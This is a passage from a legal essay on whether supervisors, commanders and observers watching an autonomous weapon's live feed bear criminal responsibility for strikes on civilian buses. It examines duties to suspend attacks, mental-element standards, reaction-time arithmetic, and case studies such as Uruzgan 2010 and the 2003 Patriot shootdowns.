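Treaties bind states, and lawyers disagree about whether the law of armed conflict also binds soldiers directly. Bo finds a fair degree of agreement that soldiers are directly bound by the duties to take precautions. The disagreement seldom decides a case, because most states impose these duties on their soldiers through military law, manuals and rules of engagement (orders about when and how to use force). If the unit in the bus example had a standing order to abort whenever the picture showed a civilian vehicle, that order would be easier to prove and apply than the treaty.

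The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is still bound by the rules in it that reflect customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, accept that most of the protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities do so. Both taught at the US Naval War College, though they were not writing for the government. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, find that the customary rules on precautions identified by the ICRC are substantially identical to the protocol's. They also note that a US Air Force pamphlet from November 1976 reproduced nearly all of the protocol's rules word for word, months before states adopted the final treaty.

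American policy adds a duty specific to autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate them to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. The directive calls weapons with a supervisor "operator-supervised", so an American supervisor would find it difficult to argue that they were not an operator.

Customary law also matters in civil wars, for which the treaties contain no rules on precautions in attack. Sassòli and Quintin report that the ICRC's study of customary law found the same rules on precautions in both kinds of war. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, whose experts were more reluctant to recognise customary rules, also applies the same rules to both, with one exception that concerns neutral states. A supervisor therefore still has the duty to suspend an attack when the enemy is a rebel group.

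Orders can make the duty more precise but cannot remove it. If the unit's procedure allows only the commander to approve an abort, the supervisor has to ask for approval at once. An order to let a munition continue even when it was clearly heading for civilians would be unlawful.

### Whether watching counts as executing an attack

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must stop the attack. Bo reports that William Boothby, a military lawyer, takes it to apply to those who execute an attack. Bo includes the operators of autonomous weapons among them, but concedes that someone could argue that monitoring an attack is different from executing it. On that argument, the person who activates the munitions executes the attack, the munitions carry out the rest of it, and the supervisor is more like a safety inspector.

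This distinction matters much less under a test suggested by Sassòli and Quintin, whom Bo quotes in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They ask "who possesses the practical possibility to take precautions", and in particular who knows the risks, rather than who has formal authority. A supervisor with an abort control and a clear picture of the situation would meet that test, whether the unit's paperwork described their job as operating the weapon or merely checking it for faults.

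The supervisor probably has a duty to suspend the attack, though no court appears to have decided the point for an autonomous weapon. Under the treaty, someone is clearly meant to be able to stop an attack after it has begun. If monitoring did not count as executing the attack, and only the launcher executed it, the duty could apply to nobody able to carry it out, because the launcher may have turned to other work by the time a bus appears.

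However, practical possibility is too broad as the only test. A contractor repairing a console might be able to see the screen and reach the abort control, but they have no part in the attack, so it would be strange to treat them as an attacker with a duty under Article 57. It makes more sense to require both a role in the attack and the means to stop it, which a supervisor has.

### The supervisor as guarantor

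In many countries, criminal law imposes duties like this on a guarantor, a person legally charged with protecting someone or controlling a source of danger. For example, a parent has a duty to protect a small child, and the owner of a dangerous dog may have a duty to control it. Bo relies on the legal scholar Duttwiler's account, in which the source of danger may be another person or a thing, and argues that an autonomous weapon counts as a thing.

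That classification seems right, because the weapon can kill, is under someone's control, and cannot itself be held responsible for what it does. It also helps the prosecutor avoid a difficulty with command responsibility, which requires a subordinate and is therefore hard to apply to a machine. A guarantor's duty depends only on the law having charged them with controlling a danger.

The guarantor role depends on control, so it can pass from one person to another. The launcher created the danger and may be the first guarantor. A supervisor who takes over the screen and the abort control takes over the role too, although a launcher who can still abort might share it. An investigator should therefore find out who was on duty when the bus appeared. If one supervisor had left and the next had not yet sat down, both may deny that they were responsible for watching the munitions, and the unit's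 handover procedure could decide which of them had the duty.

Bo limits liability for failing to stop an attack to people who had a clear duty to act and could carry it out. A moral duty is not enough, and neither is a formal assignment if the data link has failed and the abort command cannot reach the weapon.

### The commander's additional duties

A commander who takes part in an attack can have the same duty to suspend it as the supervisor, and if they planned or decided upon it they also had to verify the targets. Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol add duties that come with command. Article 87 obliges states to require their commanders to do the following:

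- prevent breaches by people under their command or control, and suppress and report those that occur;
- make sure, as far as their level of responsibility requires, that the members of the armed forces under their command know their obligations;
- take the necessary steps when they are aware that subordinates are about to commit a breach.

Under Article 86(2), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and who did not take all feasible measures within their power. Article 86(1) covers failures to act more generally and is mainly relevant to whether a supervisor can commit a war crime by omission.

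These articles refer to breaches, a wider category than war crimes. A supervisor who lets a munition hit what is obviously a bus breaches the duty to suspend the attack, even if they lack the state of mind that a crime requires. The commander sitting beside them therefore has to intervene without first working out whether the supervisor is committing a crime. The weapon is not a subordinate, so Article 87 covers its errors only indirectly, by obliging the commander to make the supervisor do their job.

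A commander who is not watching the feed still has some of these duties. They must see that supervisors know the rules, and preventing breaches would sensibly include assigning enough supervisors and making clear who may abort. Bo and colleagues find that states have not settled how to divide responsibilities among the many people involved in using an autonomous weapon. If a unit leaves this division unclear, the supervisor may wait for an order while the commander waits for the supervisor to act. That confusion would partly excuse the supervisor, but it would excuse the commander much less because the commander was responsible for preventing it.

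### Whether anyone has to watch at all

The law does not clearly require a military to assign a supervisor to an autonomous weapon. The ICRC comes close to saying that it does. It reasons that nobody can suspend an attack they cannot follow or stop, so autonomous weapons need a design that lets the user monitor them and intervene in time. But it makes an exception for weapons that do not allow this, provided that they can destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them, so it does not demand a supervisor for every weapon.

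The ICRC's argument about the choice of weapon is more persuasive. If an attacker could feasibly have used a slower weapon that a person could have stopped, the attacker cannot excuse a failure to intervene by saying that the weapon used was too fast to stop. The rules on precautions may then require the slower weapon.

McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that no rule specifies a type or degree of intervention. But people must keep the practical ability to meet their existing duties, which requires enough information about the attack and enough influence over the weapon. The law has long tolerated missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that nobody watches. McFarland therefore treats supervision as a way of managing risks, including "runaway failure", in which a weapon keeps going wrong because no one can intervene. The two strikes on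 buses within a minute show why this risk matters, because a person who could stop the munitions had a chance to prevent the second strike.

Other writers are less willing to let circumstances decide whether the law requires human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) question whether an attacker who removes human judgement and supervision can be taking all feasible precautions. Bo describes a middle position, which some experts and states support, that the law requires supervision and the ability to intervene at least where conditions are dynamic and unpredictable.

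Several states resist a general requirement of human control. In September 2026, as a UN expert group prepared to adopt its report on autonomous weapons, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This statement comes from an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record. Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, added that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as settled customary law. American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of control. In 2019 an American delegate, Karl Chang, doubted that anyone could determine what level of human control the law requires (cited in Miller 2021, *Command Responsibility*).

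The disagreement is narrower than these statements suggest, because neither the ICRC nor McFarland asks for constant direct control. A government could agree with Turkey and still accept that munitions searching for tanks near a bus route need someone watching them, while the same munitions in an empty desert may not. New rules might settle this, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

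If a military tried to protect its personnel by assigning no supervisor, nobody would have a duty to suspend the attack, but the burden would move to the people who plan and launch it. In the ICRC's view, these people must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, and without a supervisor they have no later opportunity to correct a mistake.

### The three watchers in the bus example

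The three people watching the second bus saw the same picture, but their duties differ:

| Watcher | Duty to suspend | Duty to prevent subordinates' breaches | What the duty required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes | No, unless they have subordinates of their own | Abort the munition |
| Commander | Probably, if directing the attack | Yes | Order the supervisor to abort |
| Observer | No | No | Nothing, unless orders gave them a task such as warning the supervisor |

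The supervisor's duty is the clearest. They had the assignment and the abort control, and once the second bus appeared on the screen, they could see that the target was not a tank. Their duty to stop the first strike is less certain, because the example does not specify what the picture showed before the munition hit. After that strike, constant care required the supervisor to monitor the remaining munitions more closely, and perhaps to suspend them all if there was reason to expect more buses on the road.

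The commander did not need an abort control, because they could order someone who had one to use it. Each had to act without waiting for the other, and the other's presence does not excuse a failure to act.

The observer could see as much as the supervisor but could not stop the munition, and seeing a danger does not make a person responsible for controlling it. Militaries can send a feed to analysts, trainees and headquarters staff in several places. If watching alone created a duty to suspend the attack, all of them would breach it whenever a strike went wrong. Most could have done nothing to stop the strike, so they would have no duty even under the test of practical possibility, the broadest considered here.

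An investigator should still check what the observer was assigned to do. If their orders were to look for civilians and alert the supervisor over a voice link, they had a duty to give that warning, and they breached it if they stayed silent, even though they could not abort the munition themselves.

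## What the watcher knew

To convict a supervisor of a war crime for failing to abort an attack, the prosecutor must prove the mental element as well as the duty to abort and the fact that the attack went ahead. What the mental element requires depends on the charge and the court. The strictest standards require that the supervisor knew the people on the bus were civilians, while the loosest allow a court to convict a commander who never looked at the screen.

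### Standards for committing a crime

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default rule at the International Criminal Court. It requires both intent and knowledge, and applies them differently to each part of a crime:

- The person must mean to engage in the conduct.
- For a consequence, such as a death, the person must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
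- For a circumstance, such as the victims being civilians, the person must be aware that it exists.

The leading ruling on people who merely accept a risk is the trial judgment on Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro. The International Criminal Court (2014) held that the phrase "will occur in the ordinary course of events" excludes dolus eventualis and requires "virtual certainty". A person is virtually certain of a result if they can hardly imagine it not happening, barring some unexpected event.

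The court's judges have sometimes read Article 30 more broadly. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) reports that pre-trial judges accepted dolus eventualis in Thomas Lubanga's case in January 2007 but declined to rely on it in Katanga's case in September 2008. The appeal judges confirmed the virtual certainty test in Lubanga's case in December 2014, so a return to the 2007 reading is unlikely. Kai Ambos, a scholar whom Badar quotes elsewhere, thinks Article 30 may still include versions of dolus eventualis that require awareness or certainty of the result. That would help a prosecutor only a little, because a version that requires certainty is about as strict as the court's own test.

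Virtual certainty is a test for consequences, and the crime of attacking civilians does not require one. Under *Katanga*, the attacker must have been aware that the people were civilians and have intended them to be the object of the attack. The judges treated the object of the attack as part of the conduct, which a person must *mean* to engage in. On a strict reading, a supervisor who knows that a munition is about to hit a bus full of civilians, and does not care, may lack that intention.

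A charge of murder as a war crime may suit such a supervisor better. For that charge, the court accepts that the accused was aware that death would occur in the ordinary course of events and was aware of the facts that made the victims civilians. Murder is the charge for civil wars and wilful killing is the equivalent for wars between states, but the judges thought the statute's drafters intended no difference between the two.

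The requirement in Additional Protocol I that an attacker act "wilfully" is easier to satisfy. The ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a summary of the trial judgment, explains that the word includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. The judges also required proof that the attacker was aware that the victims were civilians. If the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecutor had to show that no reasonable person in the attacker's circumstances could have believed they were combatants.

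These statements are not fully consistent, because a reckless person by definition is not sure. They probably mean that an attacker is aware enough if they see a serious chance that the targets are civilians, have no reasonable ground for thinking otherwise, and attack anyway. Other ICTY judges were more cautious. The 2005 trial judgment on Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled Dubrovnik, defined the crime as requiring an intent to make civilians the object of the attack. The judgment is quoted in a digest by the Case Matrix Network, which collects case law for war-crimes investigators.

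### Standards for superiors

The mental standards for command responsibility are looser. The ICTY's statute covered superiors who knew or "had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes. The leading ruling is the 2001 appeal judgment in the *Čelebići* case, included in *Had reason to know standard*, a digest from the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT. The judges held that general information is enough if it puts the superior on notice of possible unlawful acts. For example, a commander may have reason to know if they have heard that some of their soldiers are violent, or were drinking before a mission. The superior need not have read the information, as long as it was available to them.

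A superior is not liable under this standard for failing to seek information that nobody has provided. In 2002, appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal warned against describing the standard as negligence. The information must also point to the kind of crime at issue. A prison commander who hears of beatings does not automatically have reason to know of torture, because torture requires a prohibited purpose, such as extracting a confession.

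A superior can know enough to be liable even when the risk of a crime is not high. In 2008 the appeal judges in Strugar held that it is enough for a superior to have information alarming enough to reveal a risk and justify further inquiry. They were correcting the trial judges, who had looked for a strong risk that Strugar's troops would unlawfully shell Dubrovnik's Old Town.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes further, covering military commanders who, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes. In 2009 pre-trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, read this as a duty on commanders to find out what their troops are doing, even if no information has reached them. A commander who had no information and never asked for any could therefore be liable under Article 28 but not under *Čelebići*.

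Civilian superiors, such as intelligence officials who run drone programmes, have more protection than military commanders. Article 28 requires that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. An unread warning would not normally meet this standard, because a person can hardly consciously disregard information without knowing it exists.

Assistance has the most demanding standard at the ICC, since the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. From strictest to loosest, the standards are:

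| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | Form of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The watcher wanted to make the crime easier | Assisting a crime, Rome Statute |
| Intent and knowledge | The watcher knew the victims were civilians, and meant to harm them or was virtually certain of the harm | Committing a crime, Rome Statute |
| Wilfulness | The watcher knew, or saw a serious risk and went ahead | Committing a grave breach of Additional Protocol I, as read in *Galić* |
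| Conscious disregard | The superior ignored clear information about subordinates' crimes | Command responsibility of civilians, Rome Statute |
| Reason to know | The superior had alarming information available, read or unread | Command responsibility, ICTY |
| Should have known | A commander doing the job properly would have found out | Command responsibility of military commanders, Rome Statute |

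The knowledge standards for command responsibility concern crimes by subordinates. A commander's knowledge that the software confuses buses with tanks is therefore relevant only if the commander can also see that the person supervising the weapon may let it kill civilians.

### Deliberate ignorance and honest mistakes

Some watchers may suspect that the weapon is killing unlawfully and prefer not to confirm it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts in many countries treat it as equivalent to knowledge. The US Supreme Court defined it in a 2011 patent case as believing that a fact is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. That definition would cover a supervisor who recognises the first wreck as a bus and then switches the display from the camera to a map to avoid seeing the next target, but not one who is tired and stops paying attention.

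The Rome Statute does not mention wilful blindness. It defines knowledge as awareness and requires judges to resolve ambiguities in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that even a strong suspicion is not awareness. A prosecutor would do better to treat a watcher's decision to look away as evidence of knowledge, since people rarely avoid looking unless they have a good idea of what they would see.

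Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact only if it removes the required mental element, so the same mistake can have different effects under different standards. A sincere but foolish belief that the bus is a tank defeats a charge under Article 30. It helps much less under *Galić* if the supervisor saw a serious risk of being wrong. Under the "should have known" standard, a commander's mistake about what a subordinate is doing is no defence if proper attention would have corrected it.

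Mistakes about the law are seldom a defense. A supervisor who sees civilians on the bus but thinks the launch order made every later strike lawful still knows all the facts that make the attack criminal.

### What a live feed proves

A recording of the feed might seem to settle what the watcher knew. In fact it proves only the first of these four things:

- The image appeared on the watcher's screen.
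- The watcher looked at it.
- The watcher understood that it showed civilians.
- The watcher believed the attack was unlawful.

Proof that an image was on the screen may be enough against a commander under *Čelebići*, because available information counts even if the commander ignored it. To convict a supervisor under Article 30, however, the prosecutor must show that the supervisor looked at the image and understood it. Proving that the supervisor recognised a bus would not be enough, because they could say they thought it was carrying soldiers.

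The prosecutor usually does not have to prove that the watcher believed the attack was unlawful. The judges in *Katanga* noted that a killer need not have concluded that the victims were civilians, provided the killer knew the facts that made them civilians. Belief about the law matters mainly if the watcher was obeying an order. Article 33 of the Rome Statute can excuse a subordinate who had a legal obligation to obey and did not know the order was unlawful. It does not excuse obeying a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to let a munition hit a bus full of civilians.

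Defendants rarely admit what they understood, so courts infer it. In a passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the ICTY's trial judgment on Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, allows judges to infer a superior's knowledge from circumstantial evidence but requires them to consider the superior's specific situation. In *Katanga*, the judges relied partly on the attackers' use of machetes to infer that the killings were deliberate, because someone who kills with a machete has to be close to the victim. A video feed supports a weaker inference, because the watcher may be hundreds of kilometres away, looking at a small shape that moves for a few seconds.

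### How people have misread aerial video

Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, a study of military investigations into mistaken strikes, describes an Israeli attack on a Gaza beach on July 16, 2014. People chose the targets, so the weapon was not autonomous, but the case shows how little video may prove about what the people watching understood. Intelligence reports had indicated that Hamas fighters would gather at a compound in Gaza's harbour. At about 4 p.m. drone operators saw several figures run into the compound and identified them as fighters. The first missile killed one of them. The others fled onto the public beach, where a second missile killed three more. The four killed were boys from the Bakr family, aged ten and eleven. The attack also injured four other children.

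Journalists' photographs show that people on the ground could easily see that the figures were children, but Israeli officials argued that the drone operators could not. A military expert who reviewed the video thought it very difficult to tell that they were not adults. An intelligence officer involved in the attack testified that children and men run differently, and that he had a feeling these were adults. Military lawyers decided in June 2015 not to prosecute anyone. Israel's High Court rejected a petition against that decision in April 2022, after the state showed the judges secret intelligence.

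Krebs suspects confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Apart from the officer's feeling, the only visible sign of adulthood the state mentioned was that the figures moved "swiftly", which children on a beach also do. But if the operators believed the figures were fighters, that belief would defeat a charge under Article 30, even if bias produced it.

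The second missile is harder to excuse. After the first strike, the operators said over the radio that they were unsure where the compound ended, and that firing onto the beach might endanger civilians. Apparently nobody answered them before the second missile hit. The state cited this message as evidence of care, but under a recklessness standard a prosecutor could cite it as evidence that the operators saw a risk. The defence would reply that the operators were worried about bystanders and still thought the running figures were fighters. But the attackers identified the figures as fighters partly because they believed only Hamas could enter the compound, so doubt about its boundary should also have made them less sure who the figures were.

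In another case that Krebs examines, an army had the relevant information, but the people who decided on the attack may not have understood it. In January 2009, Israeli soldiers ordered about 100 members of the Al-Samouni family in Gaza to shelter in one house. The next morning, five men outside the house were holding firewood, which war-room staff viewing a grainy drone image mistook for rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed 21 people. The battalion's communications had mentioned the order to shelter there, but military prosecutors closed the case in 2012, finding that nobody had knowingly killed the family. A criminal court cannot treat one person as knowing everything that several people knew between them.

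An American strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on February 21, 2010 left a much better record of who knew what. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, reconstructs the hours before the strike from the military investigation. A Predator drone crew in Nevada was following vehicles that American special forces on the ground suspected of carrying Taliban fighters. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages.

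At 5:36 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later, two children. The crew objected, and the pilot asked why the analysts had not said "possible child". The pilot then told the air controller with the ground force about "two possible children". At 5:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported the potential use of human shields without consulting the analysts. When the analysts later identified an adolescent, the sensor operator answered that teenagers can fight.

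Helicopters eventually attacked the convoy and killed civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the crew's reporting had been inaccurate and unprofessional. His findings show why a court has to examine each watcher separately. The analysts understood that children were present. The crew had been told so but doubted it, and the ground commander, who had to decide whether to attack, received a weaker version of the warning. Someone in the crew's position could perhaps deny knowing that children were present, but not easily deny knowing of a serious risk that they were.

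One officer in the Uruzgan case was closer to a passive supervisor. The captain on night duty at a special forces operations centre in Kandahar had the video on a giant screen and access to the analysts' messages. He had held the post for only three weeks, and did not wake the senior officers. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told McHale, who described this as "a pretty passive kind of watching". Under *Čelebići*, the analysts' messages would count as information available to the captain whether or not he read them, but only if he was the superior of someone who committed a crime.

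### Whether a feed makes commanders more liable

Live video may make commanders somewhat easier to convict, because they can no longer say that they heard about a crime too late. Investigators have traditionally tried to place commanders near the crimes. The Case Matrix Network's list of useful evidence includes visits to front lines and detention centres, as well as warnings about related crimes, but treats a person's rank as insufficient by itself. A video feed can provide similar evidence about a commander who never left headquarters.

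The argument is strongest under the looser standards and against a commander with only one or two feeds. Someone responsible for 30 screens cannot study them all. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges also recognized in 2002 that information about the general situation does not necessarily put a superior on notice that subordinates might commit crimes. A prosecutor would have to identify something alarming that should have made the commander look more closely, such as a spoken warning or a burning bus.

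Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* objects that commanders often lack the technical expertise to predict how an autonomous weapon will behave, so it may be unrealistic to say that they "should have known". The objection is fair for predictions made before launch, especially if even the developers cannot explain the software's output, although commanders can ask for test results in plain language. It is much weaker once the weapon is visibly attacking a bus, because a commander can recognize a bus without understanding the software.

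Commanders might avoid watching to reduce their risk of liability. This could help them under *Čelebići*, which does not make commanders liable for failing to acquire information. It would probably backfire under the Rome Statute, because a commander who switched off an available feed would struggle to show that they could not have known.

### Whether the label excuses the watcher

Sometimes a watcher who sees the label "tank" will have made an honest mistake. Software may detect things that a person cannot, such as a radar signature, and a supervisor may have good reason to trust it. Mistakes can also survive several independent checks. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. Ramos authorised them to shoot, they fired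 on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. It would be unfair to treat an officer as a criminal for believing evidence that all pointed the same way.

In the bus example, the label on the second target conflicts with the picture. The label proves what the software reported to the supervisor. It is also some evidence of what the supervisor believed, but the supervisor may have trusted the picture instead. Recorded speech would be much better evidence of belief. If the supervisor said "that's a bus" at 14:00:45, they cannot use the label as a defence.

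Without such a recording, a claim of mistake can be hard to disprove. People sometimes trust a machine over what they can see, so a supervisor might look straight at a bus and accept the machine's identification of it as a tank. Under Article 30, a court that thinks this may have happened must acquit, however careless the supervisor was. The supervisor's job was to catch such errors, so a supervisor who raises this defence admits to doing the job badly. That could justify dismissal or a conviction for neglect of duty under military law, but it does not prove the knowledge that a war crime requires.

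The prosecution has a better chance under *Galić*. If the supervisor noticed the conflict between the label and the picture, they saw a serious risk that the target was civilian. If they claim the label resolved the doubt, the court can ask whether any reasonable person who saw that picture could have believed the label.

### What the first error adds

A supervisor who has just watched a munition strike a bus that its software labeled a tank has much less reason to trust that label when it is applied to another target 40 seconds later, particularly as all eight munitions probably run the same software.

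A hypothetical example shows how large the change can be. Suppose the watchers initially think there is a 90 per cent chance that the software is sound and mislabels only 1 bus in 100 as a tank, and a 10 per cent chance that a flaw makes it mislabel half of them. The chance that it mislabels the first bus is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. If it does, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, puts the chance of a flaw at 0.05 ÷ 0.059, or about 85 per cent. The chance that the software will mislabel the next bus rises to about 43 per cent.

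Courts do not calculate guilt this way, but the change would go in the same direction for most plausible numbers. A 43 per cent chance of mislabelling the next bus is far below virtual certainty, but it is a serious risk if more buses are likely to come along the road, and letting the munitions continue without checking each target could well be reckless. The first error therefore matters a great deal under *Galić*, but under Article 30 it mainly helps to show that the supervisor did not really believe the second label.

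This reasoning applies only to watchers who realised what the first munition had hit. If the picture showed smoke and the label still read "tank", a watcher may have thought the strike had succeeded. An investigator must therefore establish what each watcher saw and understood of the first strike before using that strike as evidence of what the watcher knew at the second.

For the commander, the first strike matters because it can be a warning about the supervisor. In a 2008 appeal judgment on two Bosnian army officers, the ICTY held that a superior's knowledge of subordinates' earlier crimes may, depending on the circumstances, be alarming enough to require further inquiry. If the supervisor could have stopped the first strike and visibly did not try, the commander had a warning that the supervisor might let it happen again. If nobody could have stopped it, the strike reveals a fault in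 the weapon but very little about the supervisor. The commander could not have held an inquiry in 40 seconds but had time to tell the supervisor to check the next picture.

### Each standard applied to the two buses

None of the standards is clearly met for the first bus. The label read "tank", and the example does not specify whether the picture contradicted it. Unless the picture did, or the supervisor had read test reports about buses, the supervisor neither knew the target was civilian nor saw a serious risk that it was. The commander had no alarming information about the supervisor. A commander who never asked for the test results might be at fault under a "should have known" standard for missing a defect in the weapon, but missing a defect is different from missing a subordinate's crime.

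For the second bus, the supervisor's position depends on what they understood in the few seconds when the picture showed a bus:

- If they recognised a bus and had no reason to think it carried soldiers, they probably knew enough for Article 30. They also knew that the munition would almost certainly kill people unless somebody aborted it. The remaining difficulty is whether they *meant* civilians to be the object of the attack, which is why murder or wilful killing may be the better charge.
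- If they were unsure, and had recognised the first target as a bus, they were probably reckless. That could be enough under *Galić*, but not at the ICC.
- If they sincerely believed the label, the ICC should acquit them. A court that follows *Galić* might still convict if the picture was clear enough to make the belief unreasonable and they had seen the risk of error.
- If they were not looking, they lacked knowledge under Article 30, unless they had looked away on purpose and the court accepts wilful blindness.

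The commander is easier to hold liable, because the picture was in front of them and the supervisor beside them was doing nothing. If they had also recognised the first bus, they very likely had reason to know that the supervisor might let civilians die, and a court could find that they should have known. A civilian superior in the same position would be liable only if they had noticed the clear signs and ignored them. All these standards assume the supervisor's inaction was a crime. If the supervisor honestly believed the label, there may have been no crime for the commander to know about.

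The observer may have understood the picture better than the operator or the commander. Since the observer had no duty to act, that knowledge alone does not make them liable, but it could make them the most useful witness to what someone watching the feed could see.

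## Whether the watcher could have stopped the attack in time

The munition in the bus example hit the second bus 12 seconds after locking on to it. The supervisor had a duty to abort, and may have known that the passengers were civilians, but criminal law does not punish people for failing to do what they could not have done. A prosecutor must therefore prove that the supervisor could have aborted in time, and that doing so would have saved the passengers.

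### Capacity and causation

Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) finds that most national legal systems, and the ICTY's case law, hold people liable for an omission only if they had the capacity, meaning the ability, to perform the required act. The paper takes this to mean that, with autonomous weapons, a person must have been able to supervise the attack, intervene and stop it. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC notes that the ICC similarly limits a commander's duty to prevent crimes to what the commander was materially able to do. It adds that the ability to intervene is useless if a weapon identifies and strikes its target faster than a person can judge whether the target is lawful.

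To be able to stop an attack, a supervisor needs a working abort button, a data link, a picture clear enough to judge, the training to understand it and enough time. If the supervisor freezes in panic, courts seldom treat ordinary fear as having made it impossible to act, although it may reduce the sentence.

Causation is harder to establish for an omission than for an act, because a person who does nothing does not start the events that lead to the harm. Courts usually ask whether the victims would have lived if the person had acted, but they differ on how sure they must be. German courts require a probability bordering on certainty. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Ceon Broughton, who had failed to get timely medical help for his girlfriend after giving her a drug at a festival. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt help at 90 per cent,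 and the judges held that this did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that she would have lived.

That reasoning could help a supervisor whose abort control was unreliable. If tests show that the command fails one time in ten, the defence can argue that the passengers might have died anyway. It can argue the same if an aborted munition falls to the ground, where it may still kill people if it lands beside a bus. But the supervisor has a duty to try to suspend the attack even if the chance of success is poor. Failing to press the abort button breaches that duty, even if the prosecutor cannot prove that pressing it would have saved anyone.

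In one respect, causation is easier to prove against a supervisor than against the person who launched the weapon. Bo warns that opaque software may make it impossible to trace how a launch led to a particular strike. For a supervisor, the court needs to know where the munition was going and what an abort would have done to it. Engineers can test this, and the court can largely ignore why the software chose its target.

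### Usable time in the bus example

Usable time is the period in which the supervisor can see the problem and an abort would still work:

usable time = time from lock-on to impact − picture delay − command delay

The second munition locked on at 14:00:40, but the picture was 2 seconds late, so the supervisor could not have seen this before 14:00:42. The abort took 1 second to work, so the supervisor had to send it by 14:00:51. That left at most 9 seconds to react.

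A prosecutor would prefer to start counting at the first strike, an image of which reached the screen at 14:00:02. If the supervisor then had a duty to halt all eight munitions, they had 49 seconds to do so, until 14:00:51, before it was too late to save the second bus.

The longer figure depends on more assumptions. One is that the supervisor could see what the first munition had hit. If smoke hid the wreck for 20 seconds, only 29 seconds remain. Another is that a single control could stop all the munitions, or that there was time to stop them one by one. A third is that the law required a general halt at that point, which is less clear than the duty to abort an attack on a visible bus. Still, a supervisor who recognised the first wreck had good reason at least to pause the other munitions, and a pause would have saved the second bus.

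In the time given by either figure, the supervisor must notice the alert, find the right picture, recognise a bus, decide and press the control, so only part of that time is available for thinking. If all these steps take 4 seconds, a single alert leaves 5 seconds to spare.

### Several alerts or a broken link

A supervisor can quickly run out of time to stop an attack when several alerts arrive together. Suppose three munitions lock on at the same moment, one of them onto a bus. Each is 12 seconds from impact, an abort works only if sent within the first 9 seconds, and the supervisor needs 4 seconds for each alert. The supervisor finishes the second alert after 8 seconds and the third after 12, so if the bus comes third, the abort is too late. A supervisor who checks the alerts in random order has a two-in-three chance of reaching the bus in time. With eight simultaneous alerts, the chance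 falls to one in four.

Longer delays and lost links also cut into the time, as these variations on the example show:

| Situation | Calculation | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| Second bus only | 12 − 2 − 1 | 9 seconds |
| Second bus only, picture delay of 5 seconds and command delay of 3 | 12 − 5 − 3 | 4 seconds |
| Second bus only, after dealing with two other alerts | 9 − 4 − 4 | 1 second |
| Second bus only, link fails for good at 14:00:30 | No command can arrive | None |
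| All eight munitions, from the first visible error | 14:00:02 to 14:00:51 | 49 seconds |
| All eight munitions, link fails for good at 14:00:30 | 14:00:02 to 14:00:29 | 27 seconds |

The rows about the failed link show why the starting point matters. A supervisor who lost contact ten seconds before the second lock-on could not protect the second bus once the munition had chosen it. But they had almost half a minute before losing contact to halt the whole attack, and a court could still ask why they did not.

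If the link stops updating the picture but still carries commands, the supervisor can abort without seeing the target, and may have a strong reason to do so after seeing the weapon make one error. Similarly, having too many alerts to check is a weak excuse if one button would have stopped all the munitions, but a much better one if the supervisor had to open a separate menu for each.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

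The arithmetic gives the most time a supervisor could have had. Some of the evidence about what people can do in that time comes from accidents, and the best documented involve the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two brought down friendly aircraft, killing three crew members, which *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports as an error rate of 18 per cent. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 52 per cent), but the two failures are still informative.

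The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22, 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the aircraft's identification system had a fault and that its descent matched the Patriot software's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they queried the track, received no reply and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

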